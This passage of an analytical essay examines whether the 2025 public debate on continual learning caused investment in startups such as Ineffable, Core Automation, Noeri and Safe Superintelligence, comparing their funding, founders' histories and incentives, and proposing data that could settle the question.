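The $1.4 billion total includes only the $100 million that Tworek's company raised in its first round, at a valuation of $1 billion. Early in the year he was seeking $500 million to $1 billion, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. Sacra's *Core Automation* reports that by May the company was discussing another $300 to $500 million at a valuation of about $4 billion. Axios found a regulatory filing in August for up to $500 million, but in such a filing a company gives the amount it hopes to raise.

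Including Safe Superintelligence would roughly triple the total, but the company raised its money too early for the 2025 debate to have been the cause. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion the following spring, according to The Decoder. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported that investors valued it at $32 billion by April 2025. Patel's essay appeared two months later. Sutskever had the money before he publicly agreed with Patel, and even his investors had seen little of the company's research.

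Thinking Machines is an even weaker candidate. Lightspeed's *Thinking Machines*, an investor's profile of the company, mentions "learning from real-world deployment", but in a sentence about designing research and products together. The phrase seems to mean that the company will learn from its customers, as any good software company does. Rafailov's speech shows that at least one researcher there cared about models that learn, but investors were paying for a much broader plan. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that the company also lost senior staff to OpenAI in January 2026, so researchers were moving back to the established companies as well as leaving them.

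### How large is $1.4 billion?

If a researcher costs $2 million a year including computing power (an invented figure), $1.4 billion would pay for 140 researchers for five years. Most academic groups that study catastrophic forgetting have a handful of people and a few dozen chips, so funding on that scale could change the field considerably.

Large AI companies spend far more. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested about $400 billion in buildings and equipment in 2025, much of it for AI data centers. At that rate, they spend $1.4 billion in less than a day and a half. Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement for computing power in August 2026, according to a headline on the Chinese technology site ITBear.

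Investors don't need much confidence in continual learning to pay for a company like Ineffable. In May 2026, a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, according to Reuters (2026). Suppose Ineffable's investors thought it would either become worth that much or fail completely. Ignoring the years they would have to wait, they would break even if its chance of success were

5.1 / 965 = 0.5%,

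or about 1% if later funding rounds halved their share. The largest investment in this field is therefore compatible with thinking that it will probably fail. It also contains almost no information about the date, because a success in 2035 could still make the investors rich.

Some of the money also returns to the companies that invested it. Google invested in Ineffable, according to the law firm Ashurst, and in July 2026 Ineffable announced a partnership with Google Cloud for computing power. Alphabet, Google's parent company, invested in Safe Superintelligence in the same week that it announced a deal to sell AI chips to the startup. These investments give Google customers as well as a share in any breakthrough, so they are weaker evidence of confidence in the research than the same sum from a pension fund would be.

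### Did the attention come before the plans?

The essay came out in June 2025 and most of the funding came in the following year, so the 2025 debate may have brought in the money. But the founders' histories mostly point to earlier causes.

Sutton is the clearest case. He said in Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that he moved to the University of Alberta in 2003, during an "AI winter", to keep studying how a mind with goals learns. According to The Logic, Keen Technologies raised $20 million in 2022, and Sutton joined it the next year. By the time he founded Oak Lab, he had spent decades on the idea and was already collaborating with Javed.

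Ineffable's origins also predate Patel's essay. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* that Heather Gorham, then a partner at the venture capital firm Flying Fish, approached Silver in early 2024 to learn about new approaches to reinforcement learning. Gorham wanted the firm to be among the first investors if Silver ever left DeepMind, and it later made the first investment in his company. In April 2025, two months before Patel's essay, Silver and Sutton also argued in "Welcome to the Era of Experience" that agents should learn mainly from their own experience.

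Noeri began partly because a Stanford microbiology and immunology team wanted cheaper ways to use OpenAI's models, according to its co-founder Yejin Choi, a Stanford professor quoted in *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI* (Dina, 2026). Choi's group built a small AI that learned to use other models. Hooker's interest in alternatives to ever larger models also goes back to at least 2020, when she published a well-known paper arguing that AI ideas often succeed because they suit the available hardware, whatever their merit.

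Tworek is the best candidate for someone who changed his mind during the surge of interest. ITBear's *离开大厂后，两位大模型核心人物押注新架构，探索AGI新可能* reports that he once thought reinforcement learning on a large enough scale might produce human-level AI in 2025. But as test scores rose, models remained unreliable on vague, changing tasks that no one had defined in advance, and he concluded that they needed to keep learning after release. He doesn't think longer context windows or repeated fine-tuning will achieve this. He and his co-founder Rohan Anil, who had helped lead the initial training of Google's Gemini models, want to build the ability to learn into the architecture.

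Tworek says he was reacting to the models, not to essays about them. Patel had reached a similar view after trying to use models on his podcast. When two people notice the same weakness, one will usually write about it before the other raises money, even if neither influenced the other. But founders have a reason to present their ideas as their own, and Tworek described his change of mind months after starting a company based on it.

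### What would investors have funded anyway?

Comparing these companies with similar ones that have other aims shows roughly how much money the topic itself attracted. Flapping Airplanes, founded in late 2025, aims to train AI on far less data. It raised $180 million early in 2026 and another $1 billion in October, at a valuation of $6 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*). By early December, Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, had raised $1.2 billion for Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI (AIAIAI.FYI, *Startups*, citing the *Financial Times*). These two companies raised about $2.4 billion, a billion more than the five continual learning companies together.

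Valuations show a similar pattern. Flapping Airplanes' valuation quadrupled between January and October, and Core Automation was seeking a fourfold increase in May. If investors had been paying a large premium specifically for continual learning, Core Automation's price should have risen faster than Flapping Airplanes', although an asking price is weaker evidence than a completed deal.

Flapping Airplanes is an imperfect comparison, because learning from less data would also make learning on the job easier. The same public debate may have helped both. Discovery Loop is further from the topic but raised slightly more than Ineffable. The common factor seems to be a famous researcher leaving a large AI company, and the exact research plan seems to matter less. Attention to continual learning may have influenced which plan such founders emphasized.

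### How many researchers changed subjects?

The companies have hired well-known people. Four of Silver's six new "cofounders" at Ineffable came from DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar, a program that learned to play the video game *StarCraft II*. But Silver, Sutton, Javed and much of Ineffable's research staff were already studying reinforcement learning, so they changed employers more than they changed subjects.

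The field gains a person when a researcher stops improving advertisements and starts working on how models learn. If a researcher instead takes the same project from DeepMind to a startup, DeepMind loses that person's help, and any gain depends on whether the startup offers more computing power, more freedom or better colleagues. A forecast based on the number of new companies would count both moves as growth.

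Tworek and Anil come closer to a real change, since they left reinforcement learning and pretraining, the two main activities of the large labs, to look for something new. Tworek said he left OpenAI because fundamental research of this kind was no longer a priority there. He left in January 2026, seven months after Patel's essay, so as far as he could see, the public debate had not yet changed OpenAI's priorities. But he now competes with OpenAI for money and staff, so he benefits if people believe that OpenAI neglects the problem.

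Google was working on continual learning before the 2025 debate. In December 2024, its researchers published Titans, which pairs a frozen main model with a small memory module that updates its own weights whenever the model processes surprising input. Their Nested Learning paper followed in November 2025 and drew crowds at the NeurIPS conference. The debate may have brought that paper a larger audience. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was unimpressed and told Transformer that "the idea was already around".

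Benchmarks offer slightly better evidence of an effect. *Continual Learning Bench*, from UC Berkeley, the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Snorkel AI, opens by saying that continual learning "has attracted substantial interest" but lacks a good benchmark. Two or three experts from the relevant field reviewed each task, each spending about two hours per round. The interest probably helped justify this effort, but many papers open by mentioning growing interest, so it is hard to tell whether it caused the project.

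### Who gains from an early or a late date?

Established companies gain if continual learning looks easy for them. Amodei's remark that it may be less difficult than it seems reassures potential investors in Anthropic that frozen weights won't make its models obsolete. New companies need to persuade investors that the problem can be solved soon, but not with the established companies' usual methods. Sutton's criticism of deep learning and Hooker's remark that larger models bring diminishing returns both support that argument. Sutton and Hooker may still be right, and both held these views before they had companies to promote.

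Forecasts that continual learning is far off help people who sell substitutes for it. A company whose product stores and retrieves an agent's notes would lose much of its market if models could remember on their own. Academic researchers also need the problem to remain unsolved, because funders would otherwise have little reason to support them. Snorkel AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers, benefits when tests show that models still have a lot to learn.

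Nvidia gains almost regardless of when continual learning becomes practical. It invested in Ineffable, Core Automation, Noeri and Safe Superintelligence, which will need chips throughout their research, even if it takes fifteen years. When Nvidia announced joint engineering work with Ineffable, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called systems that learn continuously "the next frontier of AI". His enthusiasm is therefore evidence that Nvidia expects demand for computing power, but it is weak evidence of when a method will work.

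At Davos in January 2026, Choi warned that safety tests may no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning after release. Ten months later, she was raising money to build such systems, so her warning goes against her own commercial interest. Noeri's design partly reflects the concern, since a person must approve each change, much as programmers review each other's code. That makes the system safer, but it can learn only as fast as the customer's staff approve changes.

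### Are notes drawing effort away from weights?

If AI companies believe that notes and skill files are enough, they may stop funding research on weight updating, which could delay it. Tworek describes how this could happen inside a large lab. Today's models earn money, and competitors release new ones every few months, so a project that needs more than a year and may fail struggles to get chips when another will improve the next release. Smaller labs then copy the leaders, and the whole industry can end up working on nearly the same problems.

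Startup funding shows no such shift overall. Ineffable and Core Automation, which are looking for new ways for models to learn, received $1.2 billion of the $1.4 billion. Noeri and Adaption Labs, which mostly avoid changing a model's main weights, received $160 million. Without Ineffable, though, the first group's total falls to $100 million, less than the second group's.

The large companies may instead be selling memory features while outsiders take the bigger risks. Google owns shares in Ineffable, so it can leave some of the uncertain research to that company and still benefit. This arrangement would slow progress on weight updating only if the outsiders lack something the large companies have. They probably lack frontier models to test their methods on, because few startups can afford to train one.

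Notes could also help research on updating weights, because a company that records every correction its customers make will have the data it needs to train a model later. Noeri already plans to change the models themselves "where it pays off", as Dina puts it. Success with notes might delay weight updating by a few years but make it work better when it comes.

### Which data would settle it?

Public records suggest that money moved toward companies that promise AI that learns from experience, but it also moved toward other companies with famous founders, and most of the best-known researchers involved were already committed to the idea.

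A better test would start with a complete list of new AI companies and their stated aims, sorted by someone who didn't know how much each had raised. Suppose continual learning companies had raised $100 million in the 18 months before June 2025 (an invented figure) and $1.4 billion since, a 14-fold increase. If funding for comparable AI companies rose sevenfold over the same period, general enthusiasm would account for $700 million of the $1.4 billion, leaving $700 million to explain. But with so few companies, one large deal can reverse the result. Without Ineffable, funding for continual learning would have only tripled, a smaller increase than for comparable companies.

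Public grants would be a useful check, because there are more of them and no single one is so large. The US National Science Foundation publishes its awards with dates and summaries, so researchers could compare continual learning's share before and after 2025. They would need to read the summaries rather than just count the term, since applicants also rename their projects to match current trends.

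The most important figures, which are how many people and chips OpenAI, Anthropic and Google assign to weight updating and how that has changed since 2024, are private. One of these companies could move 1% of a $10 billion computing budget to the problem, an amount equal to Core Automation's entire first funding round, without any outsider seeing it.
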